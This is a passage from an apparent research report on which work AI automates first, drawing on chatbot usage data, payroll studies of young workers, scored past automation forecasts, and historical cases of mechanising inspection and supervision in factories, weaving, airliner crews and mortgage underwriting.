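For each activity *j*, *c*<sub>j</sub> is the share of conversations in which the chatbot completed the task, *s*<sub>j</sub> is the share in which it could help with at least a moderate part of the activity, and *w*<sub>j</sub> is the activity's importance in the occupation. Activities that make up less than 0.05% of use count as zero. Suppose a clerk's job consists of answering enquiries, with *w* = 0.6, *c* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.5, and carrying parcels, which falls below the 0.05% threshold. The clerk's score is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24. The final score is the average of two such scores, one for user goals and one for the chatbot's actions.

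| Occupation group | Score |
|---|---|
| Information and record clerks | 0.33 |
| Computer occupations | 0.29 |
| Supervisors of production workers | 0.25 |
| Financial clerks, including bookkeepers | 0.24 |
| Financial specialists, including auditors | 0.23 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.17 |
| Supervisors of sales workers | 0.14 |
| Top executives | 0.11 |
| Other production workers, including factory inspectors | 0.08 |
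| Construction trades, including electricians | 0.07 |

Office jobs score well above manual ones, as the ratings predicted. Among office workers, clerks score at least as high as financial specialists and well above lawyers and executives. This matches tests by Mertens and colleagues, in which AI did better at clerical tasks than at professional ones.

The oversight jobs are spread across the table. The group that includes auditors scores almost three times as high as the group that includes factory inspectors. Production supervisors score much higher than most production workers, presumably because they deal with more schedules and reports, but sales supervisors score 0.30, about half as high as shop staff. Supervisors therefore do not consistently score higher or lower than the workers they supervise.

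### How well use matches the ratings

The Copilot scores correlate at 0.73 with Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 ratings. Tomlinson and colleagues think those ratings were too low for some occupations, including software developers and proofreaders, whose job is a form of oversight.

Use of Claude also fits the 2023 ratings. Anthropic found that 68% of use was for tasks the raters thought a language model could speed up by itself, and only 3% was for tasks they thought it could not speed up even with extra software. In GPT-4's version of the ratings, only about one task in seven was in the first group, so the raters were good at picking out the tasks people would bring to AI.

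Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because a chatbot's records only include work that people can type or upload. A factory camera that rejects faulty parts would not appear in either company's data.

The records give less support to the idea that AI mainly affects well-paid jobs. The correlation between an occupation's Copilot score and its wage is only 0.13. Anthropic reports that workers in the occupations most exposed to Claude earned 47% more than those in occupations with no measurable use, but the second group includes cooks, dishwashers and bartenders, so this mostly compares office work with manual work. Many sales and customer service jobs have high scores but modest pay. The gap in AI use between office and manual work seems much larger than the gap between well-paid and badly paid office work.

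Much of the possible use of AI has also not happened. Claude covers 33% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, although 94% were rated feasible for AI. Coverage is 75% for computer programmers and 67% for data entry clerks, but 30% of US workers are in occupations with no coverage. The raters thought AI could speed up authorising drug refills, for example, but Anthropic has not seen Claude do this. The law may be the reason, or pharmacies may use other software.

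### How each company's customers skew the picture

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports that match samples of Claude conversations to O\*NET tasks. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from February. In the Claude app, 35% of conversations concerned tasks from computing and mathematical occupations, which account for about 4% of US employment. A reader with only these figures might conclude that businesses adopt AI for programming first and everything else much later.

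Counts and colleagues classified about 175,000 requests made to M365 Copilot, Microsoft's workplace assistant, during one week in February 2026. Between 82 and 89% of the use was for work, compared with 27% for ChatGPT. Almost 60% of the requests were for finding information or improving existing text, and editing alone accounted for nearly a quarter of all use. But the assistant is part of Microsoft's office software, so its users are mostly people who already spend their day with documents and email. The sample also leaves out requests that people make directly inside a document or an email.

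Programming, writing and looking things up are therefore all early uses, but we can't rank them from these records because each company has different customers. Tomlinson and colleagues' 0.05% threshold partly avoids this problem, because an activity counts equally whether it makes up 0.1% or 10% of use. But the threshold still misses activities that a company's customers never use its chatbot for.

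Changes over time within one service are better evidence of an order. In January 2024, 20 kinds of user goal made up three-quarters of Copilot's activity, and by September, 28 kinds did. In the Claude app, the ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations in November 2025 and 19% in February 2026. People seem to start with a few uses and then add others, although new customers with different needs would produce the same trend.

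Checking work may be one of the later uses of AI. In the M365 data, bank employees used the assistant to evaluate the quality or accuracy of data less than Counts and colleagues expected from the work banks do. This evidence covers only one activity in one industry, and banks may already have other software for it.

### Delegation and assistance

Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input, and as augmentation if the user and Claude work on it together. In September 2025, Anthropic classified about half of the use in its app as automation, compared with 77% of the use by businesses that connect Claude to their own software. By February 2026, augmentation had risen slightly in the app, and automation had fallen sharply in the business data. The fall in automation may not mean that businesses had begun to delegate less, because Claude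 Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become a large part of the business data, and it splits one job into many small requests.

How much people delegate to AI depends on the product they use as well as the task. In the June edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) reports that a blog post typically takes 13 rounds of discussion in the app but a single instruction in Claude Code. Claude Code users gave the AI more autonomy overall, and about two-thirds of the difference came from delegating more of the same kinds of task. A company could therefore move from assistance to automation by changing its software, without AI becoming any more capable.

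The two categories are also hard to apply to oversight. When people ask Claude to check their work, Anthropic counts this as augmentation. But if a colleague used to check it, Claude has automated an oversight task. The conversation alone does not show whether a colleague used to do the checking.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI may already be affecting employment concerns people in their early twenties. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms, with a total of between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the 2023 ratings.

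Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure compares the two:

1 − (0.89 / 1.10) = 0.19

Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was 19% lower than it would have been had it grown as fast as in less exposed jobs. This does not mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. The gap has kept growing since July 2025, when it was 15%.

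Older workers had no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Total employment in the sample rose by 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by 4%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore find no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

Employers created the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Departures don't explain it, because the rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in jobs with little exposure.

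The gap also varies with how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on automation and augmentation to compare occupations. Occupations with one standard deviation more automation had about 10 points less employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25, and the difference shrank steadily with age. Occupations with more augmentation had slightly higher growth among workers over 40. This is the best evidence in the study that AI is involved, because a general slump in office hiring would not obviously vary with how people use Claude.

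### Rival explanations

Interest rates rose steeply from 2022, which may have hurt industries that happen to use a lot of AI. Employers may also have cut back on jobs that people can do from home, or on graduates in general. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in each respect. For firms with records going back to 2018, the table shows how far employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth.

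| Allowing for | Difference in growth, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after they had peaked. Education is a more serious alternative explanation. Allowing for it halves the estimate, and the remaining effect could easily be due to chance. This might mean that the market for graduates has weakened for other reasons. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn at university, so allowing for education may also remove part of AI's real effect. The study also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which supports the AI explanation.

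The gap might also reflect employers correcting for over-hiring during the pandemic. Exposed occupations did unusually well then, but by November 2022 they had returned to about their pre-pandemic position relative to other occupations, so a simple correction should have ended by that point. The gap also remains when the economists exclude technology firms and computer occupations, where over-hiring seems most likely.

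Even without AI, a general hiring freeze could hurt young workers in AI-exposed jobs most. Many of them finish university at 22 and then need to be hired, while people in other jobs often started at 18. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that 18- to 21-year-olds show a similar pattern, though that group is small and its figures are volatile.

SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the US and UK, but beginning in 2022. That timing weakens the AI explanation, because ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of that year and few employers could have reorganised their work around it so quickly.

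The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations relative to the US economy, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Anthropic used one of these surveys, which interviews the same people in successive months, and found no clear rise in unemployment in occupations where people use Claude heavily. People aged 22 to 25 started jobs in these occupations at a 14% lower rate than in 2022, but this result was barely statistically significant. Young people who don't get these jobs may take others or return to university, so they may not be counted as unemployed.

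### France, Canada and one AI company

*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) also compares occupations by exposure. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others, but the total number of employees has not visibly fallen. This resembles the American result, in which employers hire fewer young people and keep their existing staff. The French study doesn't show how many young people found temporary work instead.

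Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI must have caused at least part of the decline. AI could still have made it worse in exposed jobs. The result mainly shows that falling youth employment is weak evidence about AI unless more exposed jobs are compared with less exposed ones.

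These studies include no direct observation of an employer deciding not to hire someone because of AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, come closer by studying their own company. By August 2026, AI agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Junior posts fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026). About a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

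These are direct statements about the cause, but they come from a company that makes AI and has unusual access to it. They also don't show that junior jobs disappeared. The junior share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14% while the company tripled in size. If the technical staff also tripled, the number of junior employees doubled.

### Entrants and incumbents

In the patent study by Schmidt and colleagues, older workers in exposed occupations seem to have lost the most from earlier technologies, while AI seems to be affecting people who have yet to start work.

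One explanation is that AI takes over simple tasks first and juniors do more of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell in occupations based on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations based on tacit knowledge. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, people with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their work that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. The survey is weak support for the explanation, because the gap is modest and 30% of the respondents worked in computing. If the explanation is right, AI is automating tasks within office jobs in much the same order as earlier computers did.

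The other explanation is that employers find it easier not to hire people than to dismiss them. Suppose an accounting firm with 20 employees loses two each year to retirement and other jobs, and AI saves it two people's work. The firm can leave the two posts empty. It would then hire no trainees that year, even if AI had taken over the partners' tax research and none of the trainees' data entry. Young people would find fewer jobs regardless of which tasks were automated first.

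If employers were only avoiding dismissals, they should also be hiring fewer experienced people. Anthropic's analysis of the national survey found no fall in the hiring of workers over 25 into exposed jobs, and the company's own recruitment shifted from junior to more senior staff. Both findings favour the first explanation. But employers who need fewer people can also be choosier, and may prefer experienced applicants regardless of what AI can do.

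The contrast with the past could also be due to timing. The patent study measured employment after ten years or more, when people aged 16 to 25 at the start were 26 to 35, so it could have missed a temporary shortage of first jobs. The payroll data cover only three and a half years since ChatGPT, so older workers may be affected later if AI comes to be used for tasks that need experience.

Whatever the cause, fewer young people are getting jobs where they might learn to judge other people's work. Meanwhile, the need for such judgement is growing at Anthropic. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week just to read everything their AI agents produce.

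## Past forecasts of the order and how they turned out

Since the 1950s, people have been predicting which work computers would take over, and we can now check many of those predictions. Forecasters can be wrong about the dates, the order, or both. Suppose someone expects machines to fold laundry in 2022 and prove new theorems in 2059. If both happen ten years late, only the dates were wrong, but if the theorems come first, the order was wrong too.

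### Middle managers and thinking machines

In 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted that information technology would lead to the demise of middle management, according to *Information Technology and Work Organization* (Crowston and Malone, 1987). Middle managers spend much of their time supervising, so this was also an early forecast about oversight. For more than twenty years little evidence supported it. Then, *Middle Management Downsizing* reports, from the early 1980s nearly all of the 1,000 largest US companies said they had downsized.

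Researchers disagreed about whether computers were responsible for these cuts, and some had found that computers increased the number of middle managers. One proposed explanation is that the effect depends on how far a company centralises its decisions. In Autor and Thompson's figures, managers and executives grew as a share of US employment after 1980. These figures don't separate middle managers from senior ones, but they make a general decline of middle management unlikely.

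Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, made bolder predictions. In 1957 he and Allen Newell wrote that mathematical planning methods had so far done more for factory managers and scheduling clerks than for vice-presidents, but they expected this to change because researchers had begun to make computers solve problems that have no systematic method (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020).

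In a 1960 essay quoted in Langlois's *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), Simon expected machines to be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation in much less than 25 years. He thought computers would probably match the brain's problem-solving within a decade, but added, "We are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs."

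Simon's dates were far too early. Computers could not match human problem-solving in 1970, and organisations in 1985 still needed people for most of their work. Simon also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. He forecast the order well, though, since AI is now much more advanced in mathematics and programming than in the manual trades.

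Simon thought computers would take over the work where their advantage over people was largest, not all the work they could do better. If computers were 1,000 times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only 100 times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, he argued, companies would employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. He expected people to move from assembly and routine maintenance into design, management and personal services. He also expected companies to need fewer managers for supervision.

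In 2002, Langlois thought the essay had held up remarkably well, and similarly forecast that people would keep the tasks that need flexible judgement or movement, because machines that do a narrow set of things well would remain cheaper to build than flexible ones. Today's language models are evidence against this, since the same model can draft a contract and write a program.

*What have computers to do with management?* (1959) lists the kinds of work that automation was spreading to: repetitive clerical tasks, decisions based on numbers, routine engineering design, and problems that require discovery. If the list was meant as a sequence, it was a good forecast, since computers took over much clerical work decades before AI made discoveries in mathematics.

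### Frey and Osborne's 702 occupations

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 forecast covered far more jobs. They met a group of machine-learning researchers in Oxford and labelled 70 occupations by hand, according to whether computer-controlled equipment could do all of their tasks. They then described every occupation with nine O\*NET measures, which stood for three bottlenecks:

- perception and manipulation, including work in cramped spaces
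- creative intelligence, such as originality
- social intelligence, such as negotiating and caring for people

Frey and Osborne trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases from labelled examples, to predict the 70 labels from these measures. They then used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Occupations with a probability above 70% counted as high-risk and employed 47% of US workers. Frey and Osborne suggested that these jobs could be automated in perhaps a decade or two, but they were estimating what machines could do, not how many people would lose their jobs.

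| Occupation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks | 98% |
| Factory inspectors, testers and sorters | 98% |
| Accountants and auditors | 94% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 79% |
| Electricians | 15% |
| Mathematicians | 5% |
| Writers and authors | 4% |
| Supervisors of mechanics and repairers | 0.3% |

Among the oversight jobs in the table, inspectors and auditors scored high because their work seemed to need little creativity or social skill, while supervisors scored low because they deal with people.

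The 47% estimate depends on the 70 labels. If the Oxford researchers underestimated how soon a machine could write, the classifier would have repeated their mistake for every occupation that involves originality. Testing the classifier on some of the same labels could not reveal that mistake. Arntz and colleagues based their much lower estimate on a different objection, that people in the same occupation do different tasks.

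Employment has so far moved roughly in the direction Frey and Osborne's ranking implies. Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, used a later measure based on the same bottlenecks. Between 2012 and 2019, employment grew in both groups, by 6% in high-risk jobs and 18% in low-risk ones. Other causes, such as trade, could explain part of the difference.

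The ranking is a much worse guide to what language models can do. Jobs it rates as high-risk tend to score low on Henseke and colleagues' index of exposure to generative AI. This comparison is a little unfair, because Frey and Osborne were also considering robots, which generative AI ratings leave out. But the ranking was clearly wrong about writers and mathematicians, since AI could write usable prose and prove new theorems before it had replaced most truck drivers.

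Frey and Osborne reconsidered their forecast about ten years later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They wrote that AI had weakened the creative and social bottlenecks, especially where people communicate remotely. They still expected face-to-face relationships and work in irregular surroundings to be hard to automate.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when 32 tasks would become feasible for AI (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose, get AI to do it within a year. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers similar questions about 39 tasks (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

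The table shows the year by which the researchers, as a group, thought AI had an even chance of being able to do each task or job. For events up to February 2023, it uses the judgements of Levermore (2023), who checked the first survey's forecasts. A dash means that the survey didn't ask about the task or that the published text gives no date.

| Task or job | 2016 survey | 2023 survey | What has happened |
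|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | – | AI could do this by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | By 2033 | Not by February 2023; robots have since folded clothes in demonstrations |
| Write simple, readable Python programs | 2024 | – | AI could do this by February 2023 |
| Drive a truck for a living | 2027 | – | Driverless trucks began commercial runs in Texas in 2025 |
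| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | By 2033 | Unclear |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | By 2033 | AI did this by 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | 2045 | 2026 |
| Wire a new house | – | 2040 | Electricians still do this |
| Research and write a good machine-learning paper | – | 2042 | AI does parts of the work |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | – | 2050 | 2026 |
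| Work as an AI researcher | 2096 to 2140 | – | AI does parts of the work |

The range in the last row comes from dividing the researchers by where they earned their first degree. Europeans gave the earliest date and North Americans the latest, but all groups put AI research decades after surgery. The bestseller forecast is hard to score because sales also depend on marketing, and an author may not admit to using AI.

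Other surveys are less useful for checking the order. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks machines could do then, and what share they would be able to do in five and ten years. The typical answers were 21.5%, 40% and 60%. The 40% forecast is hard to check because it doesn't refer to a specific list of tasks. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, report that researchers surveyed in 2019 expected several near-term milestones sooner than the 2016 group did, and gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060.

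### AI results in mathematics

The largest errors in these surveys concern mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

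The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems, which the 2023 survey gave as examples of famous open problems. AI had already solved another, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that these equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

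AI also produces many less famous results. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, most of them with a single prompt.

On a strict reading, AI may not quite have met the surveys' description of either task. The famous problem had to be solved without further human input, but Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. Proving publishable theorems included deciding which theorems to prove, but OpenAI gave its model the problems. These shortfalls are small, however, compared with the roughly 20 years that remained until the forecast dates.

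In 2023, researchers expected AI to be able to wire a house five years before it could prove publishable theorems and ten years before it could solve a famous mathematical problem, but AI did both mathematical tasks first. In 2016, researchers had expected AI to fold laundry nearly 38 years before it could do research mathematics. Even if a robot can now fold laundry as fast as a shop employee, the actual gap is close to zero.

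### Errors of date and errors of order

Levermore's check of the 2016 survey helps to separate the two kinds of error. The researchers had expected AI to reach about nine of the 32 milestones by February 2023, and Levermore judged that it had reached ten. Some of these judgements are debatable, and Levermore gives a range of 7 to 15. Levermore also scored the forecasts with a standard measure:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

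*p* is the probability the researchers gave a milestone, *o* is 1 if AI reached it and 0 if not, and *n* is the number of milestones. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Multiplying all their expected waiting times by 1.5 would have worsened their score to about 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29. They were therefore about right on the general pace, and most of their errors concerned which milestones AI would reach first.

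When Levermore shuffled the forecasts randomly among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31. This suggests that the predicted order had some value, though Levermore tried only one shuffle. A shuffled forecast is also a weak opponent, because it is confident about the wrong tasks. Someone who gave every milestone the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the researchers. (Levermore rounded their probabilities down, so they may deserve a slightly better score.)

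The order can also be tested directly by comparing each of the ten milestones AI had reached with each of the 22 it had not, which makes 220 pairs. In 58 pairs, the researchers had given both milestones the same date. In 105 of the other 162, or 65%, they had given the earlier date to the milestone AI had reached. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. Some of the games may have lagged only because no laboratory made the effort.

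The forecast order has looked less accurate since then. In the 2016 forecasts, the Putnam competition and research mathematics had the latest dates of the 32 tasks, and AI has now done both. In the 2023 forecasts, two mathematical tasks again had the latest dates, this time out of 39, and AI did them within about three years.

The forecast for research mathematics was also wrong about the date, by 33 years, because AI reached that milestone in about a quarter of the expected time. Faster progress in general can't explain the error. At the same pace, robots would have matched shop employees at folding laundry by late 2017, which they did not.

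Forecast dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave dates for two events that are nearly the same. They gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116.

Simon's errors were mainly about dates. Frey and Osborne gave no dates for individual jobs, so only their order can be checked job by job, and they put writing and mathematics much too late. The 2016 and 2023 surveys are the only two forecasts detailed enough to score task by task, and they have been more wrong about order than about dates. Researchers put abstract work too late relative to manual work, though Simon had warned in 1960 that hands would be harder to replace than thinking.

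One likely reason is that people know the difficult parts of their own work best. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 which occupation would be among the last that AI could do, the most common answers were computing and mathematical jobs, followed by scientists, healthcare practitioners, managers and artists. AI research could reasonably be put last, since an AI that could do it might soon learn everything else, but this doesn't explain why researchers expected mathematics to be automated after house wiring.

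Newer forecasts give a different order. Schaal's index, for example, has science and engineering being automated well before construction. But Schaal already knew what language models could do, so the index's match with their progress so far doesn't count as a successful prediction. A better test will be whether robots still lag in construction ten years from now.

If people generally overrate the difficulty of their own work, auditors and inspectors may be poor judges of when AI could replace them. They know about the awkward cases, which matter, but AI could take over the ordinary ones first.

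## How oversight work was automated before AI

By the 1890s, steam-powered factories had created many new supervision and inspection tasks, and engineers later mechanised some of these, long before AI. If they usually did so only after machines had taken over the production work, that would be some reason to expect AI to automate execution before oversight too.

### Bright's seventeen levels

James Bright of the Harvard Business School began studying automated factories in 1954 and published *Automation and Management* in 1958. According to the encyclopedia article *Automation*, Bright made the most careful attempt to define automation, gave up, and divided production technology into 17 levels instead. Ulrich (1968), in *Stufung und Messung der Mechanisierung und Automatisierung*, lists the levels with Bright's examples, some of which appear below.

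| Levels | What the machine does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Nothing: a person works by hand (1) or with a hand tool (2) | Checking finished cigarettes; tightening a nut with a spanner |
| 3–4 | Supplies power to a hand tool (3) or a larger machine (4) that a person guides | Portable drill; simple lathe |
| 5–8 | Repeats one fixed motion (5) or a sequence (6), obeys remote controls (7), or starts when material arrives (8) | Washing machine; linked machine tools |
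| 9–11 | Measures the work (9), signals a wrong value (10), records results (11) | Scales; warning signals on an engine-block line |
| 12–14 | Changes speed, position or direction after measuring (12), rejects bad items (13), identifies the material and selects the operation (14) | Removing underfilled bottles; a machine tool that tells two castings apart |
| 15–17 | Corrects itself after the operation (15) or during it (16), or anticipates what will be needed (17) | A grinder that measures each part and adjusts itself for the next; a rocket that corrects its course |

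On this scale, machines take over doing the work before they take over checking it. At levels 3 to 8, they replace the worker's strength and then the worker's manual control. They start checking the work at level 9.

But Bright ranked machines by technical sophistication, not by date. Ulrich warns that the order of levels in any such scheme reflects its author's impressions or common opinion. Some inventions also appeared before lower-ranked ones. From 1788, James Watt's steam engines had governors that corrected their speed as they ran, a century before anyone made an electric drill. A task also doesn't have to pass through every level. Picking out bad cigarettes by hand is level 1 and picking out underfilled bottles by machine is level 13, and a factory could go straight from sorting by hand to sorting by machine.

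Bright's factory evidence was good for its time. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, a critical history of how employers organise work, Braverman reports that Bright surveyed the history of mechanisation, especially in the electric lamp and shoe industries, and then analysed 13 of the most advanced production systems in operation. They included a Ford engine plant in Cleveland, a bakery, an oil refinery and a coal mine. Bright charted the level of mechanisation of every operation in each system. Bright (1957) had already concluded in *Myths and Fallacies of Automation* that there was no such thing as an "automatic" factory, only degrees of automation. For example, a plant could have a machine that rejected bad parts next to a worker who packed the good ones by hand.

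Bright, who was mainly interested in skill, found that operators needed more of it up to level 4, because they had to control a powerful machine, and less after that. At levels 5 and 6, much of the operator's remaining work was feeding the machine, "patrolling, and inspecting". At the highest levels, inspecting devices sent corrections straight to the machine, and the operator became "a sort of watchman". Mechanising execution therefore left operators with mostly oversight at first, and later machines took over much of that too. However, Bright studied unusually advanced plants and tested his conclusions mostly with industrialists.

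### Inspecting manufactured parts

*Automation* lists mechanised testing and inspection as one of five main kinds of innovation in American factories after the Second World War. In a mid-1960s survey, 21,000 of 32,000 factories with more than 100 employees used some automatic control, measurement or data-handling equipment. The share was nearly nine in ten in the petroleum, instrument and computer industries. These figures are an upper limit on the share of factories with automated inspection, since some of the equipment was probably no more complicated than a circuit breaker.

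The simplest automatic inspection compares a measurement *x* with a target *t* and accepts the part if

|*x* − *t*| ≤ *d*

where *d* is the largest error the factory will tolerate. If a shaft should be 20.00 mm thick and *d* is 0.02 mm, the machine accepts a shaft of 20.01 mm and rejects one of 20.03 mm. An engineer chooses the limit once and the machine applies it thousands of times. This routine work was among the easiest oversight tasks to automate.

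The same measurement can also prevent errors. If a shaft comes out 0.01 mm too thick, a level 15 grinder sets itself to remove 0.01 mm more from the next one. The factory then makes fewer bad parts and needs less inspection of any kind.

A gauge finds only the faults it was built to find, so one that measures diameter would pass a cracked shaft if the diameter was right. This probably explains why, decades after automatic gauges became common, factories still employed enough inspectors for Frey and Osborne to include them in their 2013 forecast. Cost mattered too. *Automation* explains that small firms often made too few of any one product to justify an automated process, and that machines needed uniform raw materials. A worker could adjust a tool for an unusually hard piece of steel more easily than a machine could.

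### Looms that stopped themselves

American mills had power looms from the 1810s, but weavers still had to watch for broken threads, because a loom that kept running after a break would spoil the cloth. By the middle of the century, looms had a small fork that detected when the crosswise thread was missing and stopped the loom. In the 1890s, automatic looms added a similar device for the lengthwise threads and also replaced empty bobbins.

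A weaver in 1902 produced more than 25 times as much cloth an hour as a weaver in 1802, according to Bessen's draft *More/Better Machines*. The later weaver tended seven or eight power looms instead of one handloom, so each power loom produced only three or four times as much as a handloom. More of the gain came from one person tending several machines than from faster machines.

Early in the nineteenth century, a weaver with a single power loom spent 70–75% of the time watching it. By 1900, a weaver with eight looms spent about 20% of the time watching and the rest on active work, such as changing bobbins. The table divides these shares by the number of looms.

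| Share of a weaver's time per loom | One power loom | Eight power looms |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | 70–75% | 2.5% |
| Active work | 25–30% | 10% |

Weavers watched each loom about 97% less and did about 60–67% less active work on it. The 97% figure overstates how much less watching the looms needed, because a weaver with one loom had little else to do between interruptions.

Bessen (2012), in *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?*, attributes much of the growth in output to better weavers who spent less time monitoring, rather than to inventions such as the self-stopping devices. An experienced weaver presumably knew which loom was likely to need attention next. If so, weavers' growing skill at oversight accounts for part of what looks like automation.

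English mills used few automatic looms. *Cotton Mill Efficiency And Machinery* gives two reasons. Many English cloths used softer yarn, which suited the machines less well, and unions feared that employers would give each weaver more looms without raising pay in proportion.

### Airliner crews

In the late 1940s, a long-distance airliner could have two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer on the flight deck. Airlines dropped the radio operator once pilots could speak to the ground by voice instead of using Morse code. Navigators left most long-distance routes in the 1960s and 1970s, when onboard instruments could calculate an aircraft's position. The dates varied by airline and route.

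The flight engineer's job was closest to pure oversight. Engineers watched the engines, fuel, electrical power and hydraulics, and adjusted them when needed. Boeing designed the 737 to fly without a flight engineer, but union opposition kept a third crew member on United Airlines' 737s from 1968 until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. *Aviation's Safeguard*, by the pilots' union ALPA, describes the third crew member as extra eyes, ears and hands in case a pilot fell ill or the workload became too high.

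The dispute nearly caused a strike in March 1981. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reports that the union called it off when the government agreed to appoint a task force. Members of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981) flew in the cockpit on dozens of flights and heard witnesses in public. They concluded in July that the new DC-9-80 was safe with two pilots. Aviation Week (1981) reported that this finding also applied to future aircraft designed for two pilots. Eastern Air Lines had agreed to keep a third crew member on the Boeing 757, but the 757 entered service with two pilots.

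Autopilots could hold an airliner on course from the 1930s, so machines did some of the flying long before they monitored the engines. This fits the idea that execution is automated before oversight. But it was the flight engineers, who monitored the engines, whose jobs disappeared, while the pilots stayed and spent more of their time overseeing the autopilot. The aircraft still needed someone who could land it if the automation failed, and that person could also respond to an engine warning.

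Manufacturers and regulators have since considered removing another crew member. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study by NASA and the US aviation regulator that compared normal crews with crews in which one pilot rested and with pilots flying alone. Opponents cite the record of human crews. Cleared to Dream's *Reduced Crew Operations* estimates that 99.9994% of malfunctions in which pilots intervene do not lead to an accident. This estimate is good evidence that crews handle malfunctions well, but it does not show how many malfunctions one pilot or a computer would have handled.

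### Mortgage approval

Before the 1990s, a loan officer typically gathered a mortgage applicant's documents, and an underwriter, in an oversight role, judged whether the lender should accept the risk. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019) describes how statistical models largely replaced people in assessing credit risk during the 1990s. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy many US mortgages from lenders, both introduced automated systems in 1995 that approved clear cases and referred the others to a human underwriter.

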